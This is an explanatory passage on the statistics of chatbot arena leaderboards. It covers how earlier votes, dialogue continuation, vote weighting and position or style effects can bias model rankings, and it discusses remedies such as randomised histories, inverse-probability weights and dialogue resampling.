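An experiment can separate the two if the software chooses at random, after each vote, which answer the dialogue continues from. The choice then doesn't depend on the rater's tastes or the subject so far, so if A does better in dialogues that continue from its own answer, the history must be responsible. The next table adds an invented 10-point effect of the history to the example above.

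| The rater's last vote | A's next win rate if its own answer stays | A's next win rate if B's answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| For A | 73% | 63% |
| For B | 37% | 27% |

The difference between the columns is the effect of the history, including any change it causes in what the user asks next. The difference between the rows comes mostly from taste, though it would also include any habit that voting creates. Randomizing the text can't separate taste from habit, but a researcher could study habit by using the random draw of opponents. If A faces a weak model first, it will probably win, whatever the rater's tastes. The researcher can then compare A's later results with those from dialogues in which it first faced a strong model.

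Reliably detecting a 5-point effect of the conversation history would take about 1,600 comparisons in each group, and a 2-point effect about 10,000. These are small numbers for a large arena. The main drawback is that half of the users would have to continue from an answer they had just rejected.

### LMArena's results by evaluation order

The largest published analysis of later votes comes from LMArena, which released 140,000 conversations in July 2025. It scored each model on first votes alone and then on all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also fell notably, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose. Since first votes are about 70% of the total, a model whose score drops 3 points when later votes are included must score about 10 points lower in those votes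 than in first votes.

LMArena then looked more closely at two of the models that fell, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in comparisons where the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. In these, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell much less between the first vote and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell even less. LMArena concludes that Gemini models do better when the earlier answers come mainly from other Gemini models.

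The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini won less often after the first vote, while ChatGPT-4o's win rate barely changed. When the previous winner was also an OpenAI model, win rates sometimes rose in later votes and sometimes fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later votes than in first votes, which LMArena takes as a sign of strength in long conversations.

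The explanation for Claude doesn't involve carry-over, because a model that is good at follow-ups would gain in later votes whichever model had won earlier. *TurnWise* (2026) supports the idea that handling follow-ups is a separate skill. It compares a model's answers in multi-turn conversations with its own answers to equivalent single messages, and treats a win rate below 50% as a sign that the model gets worse in conversation. By the same explanation, Gemini's decline could simply mean that its models were weaker at follow-ups than at opening answers.

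The smaller decline that LMArena found after a Gemini win looks more like carry-over, but it could come from raters' tastes alone, from the authorship of the earlier text alone, or from both. Selecting comparisons that follow a Gemini win also selects raters who have just voted for Gemini. In the example with stable tastes, A's win rate rises from 50% to 68% when we count only comparisons after a win, although the earlier text has no effect. Real tastes are surely less extreme, but they bias the result in the same direction. The selected dialogues may also be about subjects that suit Gemini.

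Differences between opening messages and follow-ups could also explain part of the overall decline. On the French site, Zilinskas and colleagues found that formatting mattered much less when people voted after several messages. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one message and 7.4% higher odds after several, equivalent to 46 and 12 Elo points. Headings also mattered less, though emoji mattered slightly more. A model that wins first votes partly through its use of bold would therefore do worse in later votes even without any carry-over. LMArena adjusted its scores for style, but a single adjustment for bold would be too small for first votes and too large for later ones.

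Later votes also come from a different mix of people. Someone who votes once and leaves contributes none of them, while the dialogue with 118 votes contributes 117. If heavy users have different tastes or ask harder questions, scores will change with evaluation order. Differences in opponents seem less likely to explain the changes in score, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for opponents' strength. Simple win rates don't adjust for this, so they are weaker evidence when split into small groups.

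The Gemini models did decline in later votes, but the cause is uncertain. Arena later found a same-organisation advantage in ongoing chats, which fits LMArena's account, but users' taste could explain that too.

LMArena's data allow a better test. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, the two new models receive different histories. If the site assigns sides at random, chance decides which model gets which history, as in the coin experiment. Researchers could check whether Gemini models do better when they receive the history with the Gemini answer. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, ties and "both are bad" votes made up 36% of votes. At a similar rate, about 15,000 of LMArena's later votes would follow such a vote, though only some of them would have exactly one Gemini answer in the history and a Gemini model in the new pair.

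### A check that found no carry-over

In their experiment with paid workers and small chatbots, Liu and colleagues tested whether winning one turn helps a model win the next. If it does, a model that has just been chosen should be chosen again more often than it is overall. They compared how often workers chose the same model in two consecutive turns with the models' overall win rates. The gaps between models were not consistently larger in consecutive turns, so they concluded that each turn could count as an independent observation.

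Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why wins, unlike ties, didn't cluster. Workers may not have favoured a particular kind of answer from one turn to the next, or the models may have adapted to the dialogue well enough that an early advantage didn't last. Liu and colleagues think ties clustered because some workers often declared them. If so, those votes were correlated without one result influencing the next.

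Stable tastes would also have made workers choose the same model repeatedly. The absence of this pattern is therefore evidence against both strong tastes and strong carry-over, unless negative carry-over cancelled out the tastes.

The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The forced-choice version had about 200 turns per pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for the difference between a model's win rate after a win and after a loss. The versions that allowed ties had about 670 turns per pair, which reduces the margin to about 8 points. A carry-over of 0.4 should have been obvious, but one of 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers had also dropped the first turn of every dialogue, because it was usually a greeting, so the check could not measure the effect of a win on that turn.

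The models are a bigger limitation. All four were versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they differed only in size or in the conversations used to train them. Answers from models this similar have little distinctive style to carry into later turns. Current chatbots write long answers with recognisable layouts and detailed suggestions that later messages build on, so more can carry over. The workers were also paid to make small talk, which gave them less reason to keep to the direction an answer had set than someone planning a dinner would have.

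The version of the task that always picked the history at random when no single answer won comes close to the coin experiment. It contained about 330 such turns across the three pairs of models. A comparison of what followed them would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could detect only a large effect. Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Does it matter who wrote the history?

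The text of a conversation can carry an advantage into later comparisons only if a model performs differently depending on who wrote the earlier answers. Bai and colleagues saw a sign of this while training Anthropic's chatbot. They estimated the Elo scores of successive versions with a preference model, software trained to predict people's choices. For these estimates, each version wrote a single answer at the end of a dialogue produced by other models. In the live comparisons, the two versions being compared had written all the earlier answers between them.

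The estimates were much too high. When the researchers applied the preference model to the live dialogues, a considerable part of the gap disappeared. The history clearly made a difference, but users' messages also differed in the live dialogues, so authorship may not have been the reason.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, isolated the effect of authorship much better. They had each of nine models write the last answer in a dialogue whose earlier answers came from itself or from one of the other eight. The user's messages stayed the same, and software scored the answers. One test asked ten questions about a passage, and the other added new instructions at each of three turns, such as a required keyword or a maximum length. They ran 200 dialogues per test for each combination of earlier and final model.

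Changing which model wrote the earlier answers made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 72 combinations on the questions and 18 of 72 on the instructions. Chance alone would produce about 4 in each case. On the instructions, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano had the 13-point gain when it followed answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a weak model can copy a good example.

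These results make it possible to work out whom a shared history favours. Suppose B's score changes by x when it reads A's earlier answers and not its own, and A's score changes by y when it reads B's. If both continue from A's text, A's usual lead shrinks by x. If both continue from B's text, it grows by y. So

advantage to A of continuing from its own text = −(x + y)

An early win therefore helps through the text only if reading the other model's answers does more harm than good on balance. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, x is 13.1 points and y is −3.5, so Claude's lead is 9.6 points smaller after its own answers than after its rival's. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the effect is reversed, and each model does 6.6 points better against the other after its own answers. These figures are uncertain and come from benchmark scores rather than votes, but carry-over through the text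 can evidently help or hurt the early winner.

Khraishi and colleagues' results can also be compared directly with LMArena's account of Gemini. On the instruction test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after every other model's answers than after its own, by 4.5 to 8.6 points. On the questions, the changes were small and went in both directions. So Gemini 2.5 Flash has no general weakness with text from other companies. The biggest gain came after another Gemini model's answers, but GPT-5.2's answers helped almost as much. Neither test measured style or tone, so human raters may still find Gemini's answers less appealing when they follow another model's answers.

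Models from one family don't always continue each other's text smoothly either. Among the three GPT-5 models, changing the author moved scores on the questions by at most 1.3 points, but on the instructions, GPT-5 nano scored 10.6 points higher with GPT-5.2's answers. This may help explain why LMArena's test by company gave mixed results for OpenAI.

A model's own words can also change its next answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 models with downloadable weights pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's first answer, without asking the model to be consistent, and measured how the second answer changed. In 21 of the models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points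 on average.

In 15 of the 22 models, an inserted "yes" lowered the chance of a second "yes" more often than it raised it. Some of this is reasonable, because agreeing that chess is a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one model the pattern depended on its instructions. A first "yes" made a second more likely in 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer a survey, and in 81% when it was told to be a helpful assistant. One-word answers look the same whichever model writes them, so the experiment can't show whether a model continues its own text better than a rival's. But it suggests that a site's hidden instructions to its models could affect the size and direction of carry-over.

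If carry-over varies this much between models, an average near zero across a whole site would not be very reassuring. Some pairs could have a positive r and others a negative one, and those differences could change the order of a ranking.

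## Which dialogues last long enough to be compared again

Votes cast later in a dialogue can mislead even if earlier results don't affect them, because they come only from dialogues that users chose to continue. Those dialogues differ from the rest in their subjects, users and earlier answers. If a site accepts a vote at every turn, the longest dialogues also supply the most votes.

### Why some dialogues continue

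Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of the conversations that Chen and colleagues used to study congestion on the French government's arena. They did so in only 8.8% of the conversations in another of the team's samples, where each conversation opened with a recently repeated message, such as a request for the capital of France. A question like that leaves little to follow up. The visitors may differ too, since many of those in the second sample were typing a message that someone had assigned to them.

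People who continue a conversation once usually continue again. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT, users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. Conversations may become more absorbing as they go on, but the early departure of users with quick questions could produce such a jump by itself. Suppose a fifth of dialogues are projects, whose users continue after 80% of answers, and the rest are quick questions, whose users continue after 5%. If these rates stay constant, 20% of all dialogues continue after the first answer. Four fifths of those are projects, so 65% continue after the second answer and 79% of the remainder continue after the third.

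A better answer can make a conversation longer or shorter. *TurnWise* describes two common patterns in more than 200 conversations read in preparation for its benchmark. Some users had a specific result in mind and kept asking for changes until they got it. Others were exploring a subject and followed up on what they had just learned. A poor answer prolongs the first kind of conversation, while an interesting answer prolongs the second.

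Ending a conversation is just as ambiguous. A user who asks for a recipe may leave because it is exactly right, or because it is useless and trying again seems pointless. Chen and colleagues therefore treat continuation as a behavior, not as a measure of satisfaction.

This ambiguity makes it hard to predict even the direction of the bias. In the earlier example, A did better after good answers, users continued mostly after good answers, and A won 55% of the second comparisons. If users instead continue mainly to repair poor answers, and the two rates of continuing are swapped, A wins 45% of them.

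Raters can also dislike an answer without ending the conversation. The instant replays on the French site lost most of their votes, but each replay raised the chance of a second question by only 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to 1.9). One reason may be that visitors to an arena always have a second answer to work with. A bad answer might matter more to someone using a single chatbot.

### Slow answers and the next question

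Chen and colleagues also measured how delay affects continuation, using the same definition of slowness as in their analysis of votes. The chance of a second question fell from a base of 23.1% by 1.8 percentage points for each log unit of extra time (2.7 times as long), or about 1.3 points for each doubling. The drop was 1.5 points per log unit when they compared each visitor's own faster and slower conversations, so differences between patient and impatient people don't explain it.

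The estimate based on busy servers was similar, at 2.0 points, but much less certain. Its margin of error was also about 2 points, and the interval included zero once the analysis allowed for congestion lasting several days.

Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Across the fastest eight tenths, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the chance of a second question varied by less than half a point. In the two slowest tenths, where typical waits were 55 and 111 seconds, the chance was 0.9 and 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. These figures come from the simple comparison, so other problems that occur when the site is slow, such as a page that stops responding, may have contributed.

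Delays of this size would only slightly affect which dialogues continue. Suppose half of all first exchanges take twice as long as the other half, and A wins 60% of second comparisons after a fast exchange but 40% after a slow one, a far bigger gap than seems likely. If 23.1% of users continue after a fast exchange and 21.8% after a slow one, A wins 50.3% of second comparisons instead of 50%, a false lead of about 2 Elo points. The difference between quick factual questions and other requests could matter much more, since it more than doubles the rate of continuation.

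The French site takes one final vote per conversation, so a visitor who stops early votes on a shorter dialogue. Arena accepts another vote after each comparison, so a visitor who stops early there would give up the chance to vote again.

In the WildChat data, which cover ordinary chatbot use, people were also more likely to stop after slower replies. Across 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, each log unit of slowness lowered the chance of another message by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 39.2%. The estimate based on congestion, which compared models in use during the same hour, was 1.8 points. The median reply took 6 seconds, much less than on the French site, and most of the drop in further messages came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth.

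The first reply matters most in determining which dialogues reach a second comparison, but the WildChat evidence on first replies is weak. The estimated loss from congestion was 1.2 points for first replies, with a margin of error of about 2. The effect was clear for later replies and for GPT-3.5, an old model, but the estimate for GPT-4 and its successors was slightly positive and very uncertain. Comparing only replies sent to the same internet address raised the estimated loss from 1.8 points to 6.7, so the result depends heavily on which users are compared. WildChat also leaves out conversations with toxic content, which may have been longer or shorter than the rest.

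### Counting votes or counting dialogues

Suppose people compare A and B in 100 dialogues, without ties. In 80 of them they vote once, and A wins 60% of the votes. In the other 20 they vote five times, and A wins 40%.

| | Dialogues | Votes | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| Five votes each | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 180 | 88 |

Counting each vote once gives A 88 of 180 votes, or 48.9%. Counting each dialogue once gives

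0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A is 8 Elo points behind by the first method and 42 points ahead by the second. The 56% measures how A does in a typical dialogue, which suits someone choosing a chatbot for their next conversation. The 48.9% measures how A does in a typical comparison, so it suits a company that cares about the total number of requests handled well, if its requests resemble the ones people compared.

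The two figures differ by

vote-weighted rate − dialogue-weighted rate = covariance(votes in a dialogue, A's win rate in it) / average votes per dialogue

The covariance is negative when A does worse in dialogues with more votes. Here it is −0.128, and dividing by the average of 1.8 votes per dialogue gives a gap of −7.1 percentage points. If A did equally well in short and long dialogues, the gap would be zero no matter how much dialogue lengths varied.

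Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a trial that compared two rules for giving blood transfusions at six hospitals. They estimated the effect of the rule twice, first giving each patient equal weight and then giving each hospital equal weight. The estimates differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. On one scale of patients' health, the difference between the rules was 4.15 points when patients had equal weight and 2.84 when hospitals did.

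With only six hospitals, chance could explain much of that. But the largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, whereas one dialogue on an arena can have a hundred times as many votes as another. In the *CRT-Estimands Framework*, current guidance for such trials, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state whether individuals or groups get equal weight. A chatbot ranking that accepts several votes per dialogue should likewise state whether votes or dialogues get equal weight.

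Neither method covers dialogues that end without a vote. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* makes the general point that groups with no observed members are left out of both averages. On the French site, visitors cast a final vote in only 36% of conversations, so most conversations do not affect its ranking.

The number of votes per dialogue was very uneven in LMArena's 2025 data. The average was about 1.4, since about 70% of votes were first votes and each dialogue has exactly one, but one dialogue had 118. Even that was less than 0.1% of the 140,000 votes released, so no single dialogue could move the ranking much. Together, the 30% of votes that came after the first could move it if longer dialogues consistently suited certain models.

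LMArena counted only one vote per dialogue when it described the subjects and languages in its data, to avoid over-representing long sessions, but its ranking counts every vote. Both choices are defensible, but together they mean that the published mix of subjects differs somewhat from the mix behind the scores. LMArena still invites users to vote as often as they like and says that every vote makes the ranking more accurate and diverse, though a tenth vote from the same person on the same subject adds much less diversity than a first vote from someone new.

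Long conversations can dominate the sample even if none contains more than one comparison. In Scale AI's Voice Showdown, the software offers a comparison on fewer than 5% of spoken messages. A conversation with 20 messages therefore has about 20 times as many chances to be included as a conversation with one. Gosai and colleagues report that more than half of the comparisons came after the first turn, and some after the twentieth.

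### Do models get worse in long conversations?

Gosai and colleagues also found that most voice models do best on the first turn and win less often as conversations go on, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime models improve slightly. Win rates can't show that "Models degrade in conversation", as VentureBeat's heading for this finding said, because they only measure models against each other. If a tie counts as half a win, the average win rate is 50% on every turn. If every model got worse by the same amount in long conversations, no win rate would change.

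A model's win rate can also fall later in a conversation even if its answers don't get worse. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons on quick questions and 40% on projects, at every turn. At the first turn, 80% of dialogues are quick questions and 20% are projects. After each turn, 20% of the quick questions and 80% of the projects continue. A's overall win rate then falls from 56% at the first turn to 50% at the second and 44% at the third, because projects make up a growing share of the comparisons.

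| Turn | Projects as a share of remaining dialogues | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 56% |

As conversations get longer, A seems to get worse and B better, but only the mix of dialogues has changed. LMArena considers Claude 3.7 Sonnet strong in long conversations because it won more often in later votes, but a change in the mix of dialogues could also explain its higher win rate.

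Something similar may explain the results for GPT Realtime. Gosai and colleagues attribute its improvement to an ability to handle long contexts. But VentureBeat reports that these models are weak on the short, noisy messages common early in conversations. As those messages become rarer as a conversation goes on, the models would win more often without getting better at long conversations.

The reasons users gave for rejecting spoken answers fit either explanation. Poor content accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on. Content may have become worse, but the software asks for a reason after every loss, so other reasons will make up a larger share if models mishear people less often. People whom the models keep mishearing may well give up early, leaving mostly users with clear speech and quiet rooms.

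Users keep talking to the winner of a comparison, so a challenger that appears late in a conversation is more likely to face a model that has already won a comparison there. Facing stronger opponents could lower the challenger's raw win rate. This effect is probably modest, since comparisons are rare and most conversations would reach the eleventh turn without one.

Arena corrected a related mistake in its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. It based one score only on the turns that followed a user's correction, checking whether the model had fixed its work. As Arena explained in September 2026, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks and fixes 5, while another makes 40 and fixes 24. The first scores 50% and the second 60%, though the first leaves only 5 tasks wrong and the second leaves 16. Arena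 now scores every turn that it can judge, so a model also gets credit for getting something right the first time.

### Studies that can tell ability from selection

One way to check for selection is to compare early and late votes from the same dialogues. In the example above, A wins 44% of third-turn comparisons and also won 44% of first-turn comparisons in those same dialogues, so its answers haven't deteriorated. But this check works only if users' decisions to continue don't depend on which chatbot won. If they tend to continue after A loses, A will look bad in the first votes of the dialogues that continue and then seem to improve.

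Setting the length in advance avoids that problem. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, paid workers chatted for six turns whatever they thought of the answers, so few dialogues should have ended early. A change in win rate between the first and sixth turns would then mostly reflect what happened in the dialogue, though it could also arise because people ask for different things in opening messages and follow-ups.

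*TurnWise* removes this difference by keeping the final request the same. Each request makes sense on its own, and a model answers it both alone and after up to seven related exchanges, with earlier answers from an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4.1 then chooses the better answer. No user decides whether to continue, so selection can't explain a difference between the two settings.

An AI judge compared each model's answers at the end of a dialogue with its answers to the request alone. For nine of the ten models, the later answers won less than half of the comparisons, from 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B to 48.5% for Qwen 3 32B. Qwen 3 8B's later answers won 53.2%. So a longer dialogue can lower the quality of answers, as rated by an AI judge, and by different amounts for different models.

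The size of the decline is less certain. GPT-4.1's answers after a dialogue won only 42.0% of comparisons with its own answers to the requests alone. But when the judge compared GPT-4.1's answers with GPT-4's answers to the requests alone, GPT-4.1's win rate was 82.5% after a dialogue and 83.4% without one. Only the second test adjusts for answer length, so the first result may simply reflect GPT-4.1 writing shorter answers in the middle of a conversation.

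*TurnWise* also covers only part of real dialogues. An AI model wrote the users' messages, and because each one has to stand alone, none of them corrects a mistake or asks for a change to the previous answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that most later messages in real conversations don't stand alone. To test models on those messages, researchers could stop real conversations at a randomly chosen follow-up, have several models answer it from the same history, and ask people to compare the answers. This would measure which model handles that follow-up best, but not whether the conversation had made each model better or worse, because there would be no equivalent single message to compare against.

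## Correcting the bias in the design and in the analysis

An arena can prevent some biases in how it collects votes and correct others afterwards with a statistical model. Prevention is more reliable, because a model can correct only for influences that the site recorded. But most preventive measures make a comparison less like ordinary chatbot use.

### Designing the comparisons

The most thorough remedy is to start a new conversation for each comparison. The answer that won an earlier vote then cannot influence the next two answers, and votes do not depend on whether a user chose to continue to another comparison. But if people vote after one exchange, the ranking does not reflect how well the chatbots handle follow-up messages.

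Sending follow-ups to the models without the earlier dialogue doesn't fill this gap. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) tested what happens when a model receives only the last message of a conversation. An AI judge rated the answer materially different in 44.7% of cases. In customer support, for example, the model may answer at once when it would otherwise have asked a clarifying question.

If the dialogue has to continue after a vote, the site can choose at random which answer stays in it, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Winning the vote then no longer makes a model more likely to continue from its own answer. But raters still remember how they voted, and those who continue are still a self-selected group.

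To limit how often users have to continue from an answer they rejected, a site could randomly choose which answer the conversation continues from after only one vote in ten. Users would then continue from the rejected answer after about 5% of votes. With roughly 42,000 later votes, as in LMArena's 2025 data, a site that kept the same two models in each dialogue would get about 2,100 randomised votes after each model's text. That is enough to detect an average effect of 5 percentage points, but not to estimate the effect for every pair of models.

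Another option is to balance the histories. Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes several treatments in turn and one drug may still be working when the next begins. Taste panels face it too, because a strong flavour lingers. Both leave a gap between treatments or samples and vary the order.

Even when each item appears in every position equally often, the order can still bias the comparison. Suppose tasters try four coffees in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each coffee takes each position once, but B comes right after A in three of the four orders. If A is bitter and makes the next coffee taste sweeter, only B benefits. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB solve this, because each coffee comes right after each of the others exactly once.

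For chatbots, the equivalent is to have A and B continue equally often from A's text and from B's. Both models then continue from their own text equally often, but the result still differs from what a user of only one model would experience. Based on Khraishi and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, balanced histories would make Claude's lead (13.1 + 3.5)/2 = 8.3 points smaller than if each model had continued its own conversation.

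Randomly reassigning the models to sides for each vote keeps a rater's trust in one side from favoring the same model throughout a conversation. This is practical only when both models share a conversation history.

Using random histories or assigning new sides doesn't affect who continues the conversation. A researcher can remove that source of selection by fixing the number of turns in advance, as Smith and colleagues did with paid workers. But some people will then keep talking after they have what they wanted, and a free website can't require its visitors to continue.

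### Adding terms to the ranking model

The Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the difference between two strengths. Scale AI's text ranking adds other possible influences to that difference. In simplified form,

log-odds that the left answer wins = a − b + p + c × F + g₁ × length + g₂ × formatting + g₃ × loading time

Here a and b are the strengths of the models on the left and right, and p is the advantage of the left side. F is 1 if the left answer comes from the model already in the conversation and −1 if the right one does, so c is the advantage of being the current model. The last three terms use the differences between the two answers in length (in tokens), number of formatting elements and time (in seconds). Software estimates these effects together with the strengths.

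Suppose being the current model adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and A is the current model in 80% of its comparisons with B, while B is the current model in the other 20%. Without a term for this advantage, the analysis would overstate A's lead by about 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, or 10 Elo points. With the term, the software can compare A's results as the current model with its results as a challenger.

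This works only if A has played both roles. If A were always the current model, a 60% win rate could mean that A is better or that current models have an advantage, and more votes would not settle which. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI judges that may favour models from their own company. Scale AI reduces the risk by prioritising pairs that it has compared less often. Its users chat with GPT-4.1 far more than with any other model, but the comparisons are spread more evenly.

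Length was strongly associated with votes in Scale AI's data. The left answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The table shows how adjusting for each feature changed the ranks of six of the 13 models. Models can share a rank because a model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it.

| Model | Before these adjustments | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
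|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers, so adjusting for length lowered their scores the most. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth. With all three adjustments, it was ninth again. The effects of the adjustments aren't additive, partly because long answers tend to contain more formatting and take longer to load. A change in rank after a combined adjustment therefore can't be attributed to one feature.

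Scale AI doesn't publish the estimated advantage of the left side or of the current model in this ranking, so readers can't tell how much those two terms matter.

A position term is useful even when software assigns the sides at random. Random assignment stops position from favouring one model, but position bias still shrinks the measured gaps between models, as the earlier examples showed. *OSCAR* derives the same shrinkage for AI judges. When a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, a model without a position term recovers only about 36% of the judge's true sensitivity to quality. This prediction closely matched the results for 15 real judges, and adding a position term reduced the error in predicting new judgements by 14% to 23% across four datasets.

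Adding a position term to the analysis would usually make little difference when people vote in a chat arena, because position has little effect on their votes. On the French site, Zilinskas and colleagues found that the first of the two listed models won 49.9% of decisive votes. The term would matter much more for Copilot Arena, whose users chose the top completion 86% of the time.

Evaluation order is harder to include because it is the same for both answers in a comparison, so a term for it would add the same amount to both models' strengths and leave the predicted result unchanged. The analyst instead has to estimate one strength for each model from first votes and another from later votes, which nearly doubles the number of strengths to estimate. If 900 of a model's 3,000 votes are later votes, the interval around its later strength will be about 1.8 times as wide as that around a single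 score from all its votes.

A term for who wrote the conversation history can be coded like the term for the current model, with a value of 1 if the left model's company wrote the previous answer, −1 if the right model's company did, and 0 if both or neither did. Arena's correction for models from the same organisation addresses this kind of advantage. But unless the answer that stays in the dialogue is chosen at random, the term will also reflect the preferences of raters who have just voted for that company's model. It may therefore improve the ranking's predictions without measuring the effect of the text itself.

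### Three ways to use repeated votes

The simplest approach is to count only the first vote in each dialogue, so that neither earlier votes nor the decision to continue after a vote can bias the score. The result measures how models do in first comparisons, and extending the ranking to later ones requires assuming that the models' strengths stay the same. In LMArena's data, this would discard about 30% of votes and widen the confidence intervals by at most about 20%. This approach doesn't help with people who leave without voting.

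A second approach gives every dialogue equal weight, so each vote in a dialogue with five votes counts for one fifth. This keeps a few long sessions from dominating the result and can change which chatbot leads, as in the earlier example where A had 48.9% of votes but averaged 56% across dialogues. The average is a reasonable summary of a typical dialogue if the results of the votes don't affect when people stop.

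If the result of a vote affects whether people continue, weighting all dialogues equally can create a bias of its own. Suppose A and B are equally good, and people cast a second and last vote only if A won the first. Half of the dialogues then contain a single win for B. In the other half, A wins the first vote and half of the second votes, so its average share is 75%. Across all dialogues, A's average is (0% + 75%)/2 = 37.5%, although it wins half of all votes. In a milder case, where people are 10 percentage points more likely to continue after a win for A, equal weighting lowers A's average by 1.25 percentage points, or about 9 Elo points.

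The third approach gives more weight to votes from dialogues that were unlikely to get so far:

weight of a vote = 1 / estimated chance that its dialogue reaches that vote

This corrects the opening example. In that example, users continue after 60% of good first answers and 20% of poor ones, and A wins 60% of second comparisons after good first answers and 40% after poor ones. The table begins with 100 dialogues.

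| First answer | Dialogues | Second votes | Weight of each | Weighted votes | Weighted wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 30 | 1.67 | 50 | 30 |
| Poor | 50 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | | 100 | 50 |

A wins 22 of the 40 second votes, or 55%, without the weights and 50% with them. Each of the ten votes after a poor answer counts three times as much as one after a good answer, so the weighted result depends more on those ten. The 40 weighted votes are about as informative as 30 equally weighted ones.

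The correction assumes that the site has recorded everything that affects both whether a dialogue continues and which model then wins. If the site had not recorded which first answers were good, every vote in this example would get the same weight and the estimate would return to 55%. Every kind of dialogue must also have some chance of continuing, because weighting cannot replace comparisons that never happen.

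A site could estimate the chance that a dialogue continues from the subject, the user's past behaviour, the previous vote and the answers themselves. The estimate should also include waiting time, because Chen and colleagues found that slow first answers make a second question less likely. Even with a perfect estimate, the corrected results would show what would happen if every dialogue continued, which is an odd goal when many people ask one question and have nothing to add.

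Some arenas already weight votes, but they do it to correct for how the site chooses matchups. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares browser games made by AI agents, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site chose that matchup. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar correction and says that scores "remain unbiased" however the site sets those probabilities. This correction can remove bias from the choice of models, which the site controls, but not from users' decisions to continue, because nobody knows the probabilities of those decisions.

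First votes are probably the best basis for the main score in a general ranking because they need the fewest assumptions. Later votes are still valuable as a separate score for follow-ups, and weighting them by the chance of continuing could show how sensitive that score is to selection.

### Why ten votes from one dialogue are not ten independent votes

A rater's tastes and the subject often stay the same throughout a dialogue, so a second vote partly repeats the information in the first, even if the first didn't influence it.

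For dialogues of similar length, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

equivalent independent votes = votes / (1 + (votes per dialogue − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if votes in the same dialogue have nothing in common and 1 if they are always identical. Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 667 turns to detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably when workers could select both answers or neither. Their two-model dialogues contributed 9.5 turns each on average. If the correlation were 0.1, the 667 votes would be worth

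667 / (1 + 8.5 × 0.1) = 667 / 1.85 ≈ 360 independent votes

The confidence interval should then be 36% wider, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 14 points instead of 10. The assumed correlation of 0.1 is modest. It would arise if half of the raters chose A 66% of the time and the other half chose it 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues' check for clustered wins could have missed a correlation of this size.

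Longer dialogues can't make up for having too few of them. The 667 votes would come from about 70 dialogues, and however many more votes people cast in those dialogues, the total would never be worth more than about 70/0.1 = 700 independent votes.

The usual remedy is to resample whole dialogues. Software draws dialogues at random from the data, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original sample. It then refits the ranking using all the votes from those dialogues, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's scores forms its 95% confidence interval. Resampling single votes would treat votes from the same dialogue as independent and make the interval too narrow.

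When people take part in several dialogues, the software should resample people rather than dialogues. Workers in Liu and colleagues' experiment completed an average of 2.3 conversations, and one completed 18. Scale AI's ranking depends less on very active users, since 95.3% of its comparisons came from people who made fewer than 20. But even 20 votes from one person can be far from independent.

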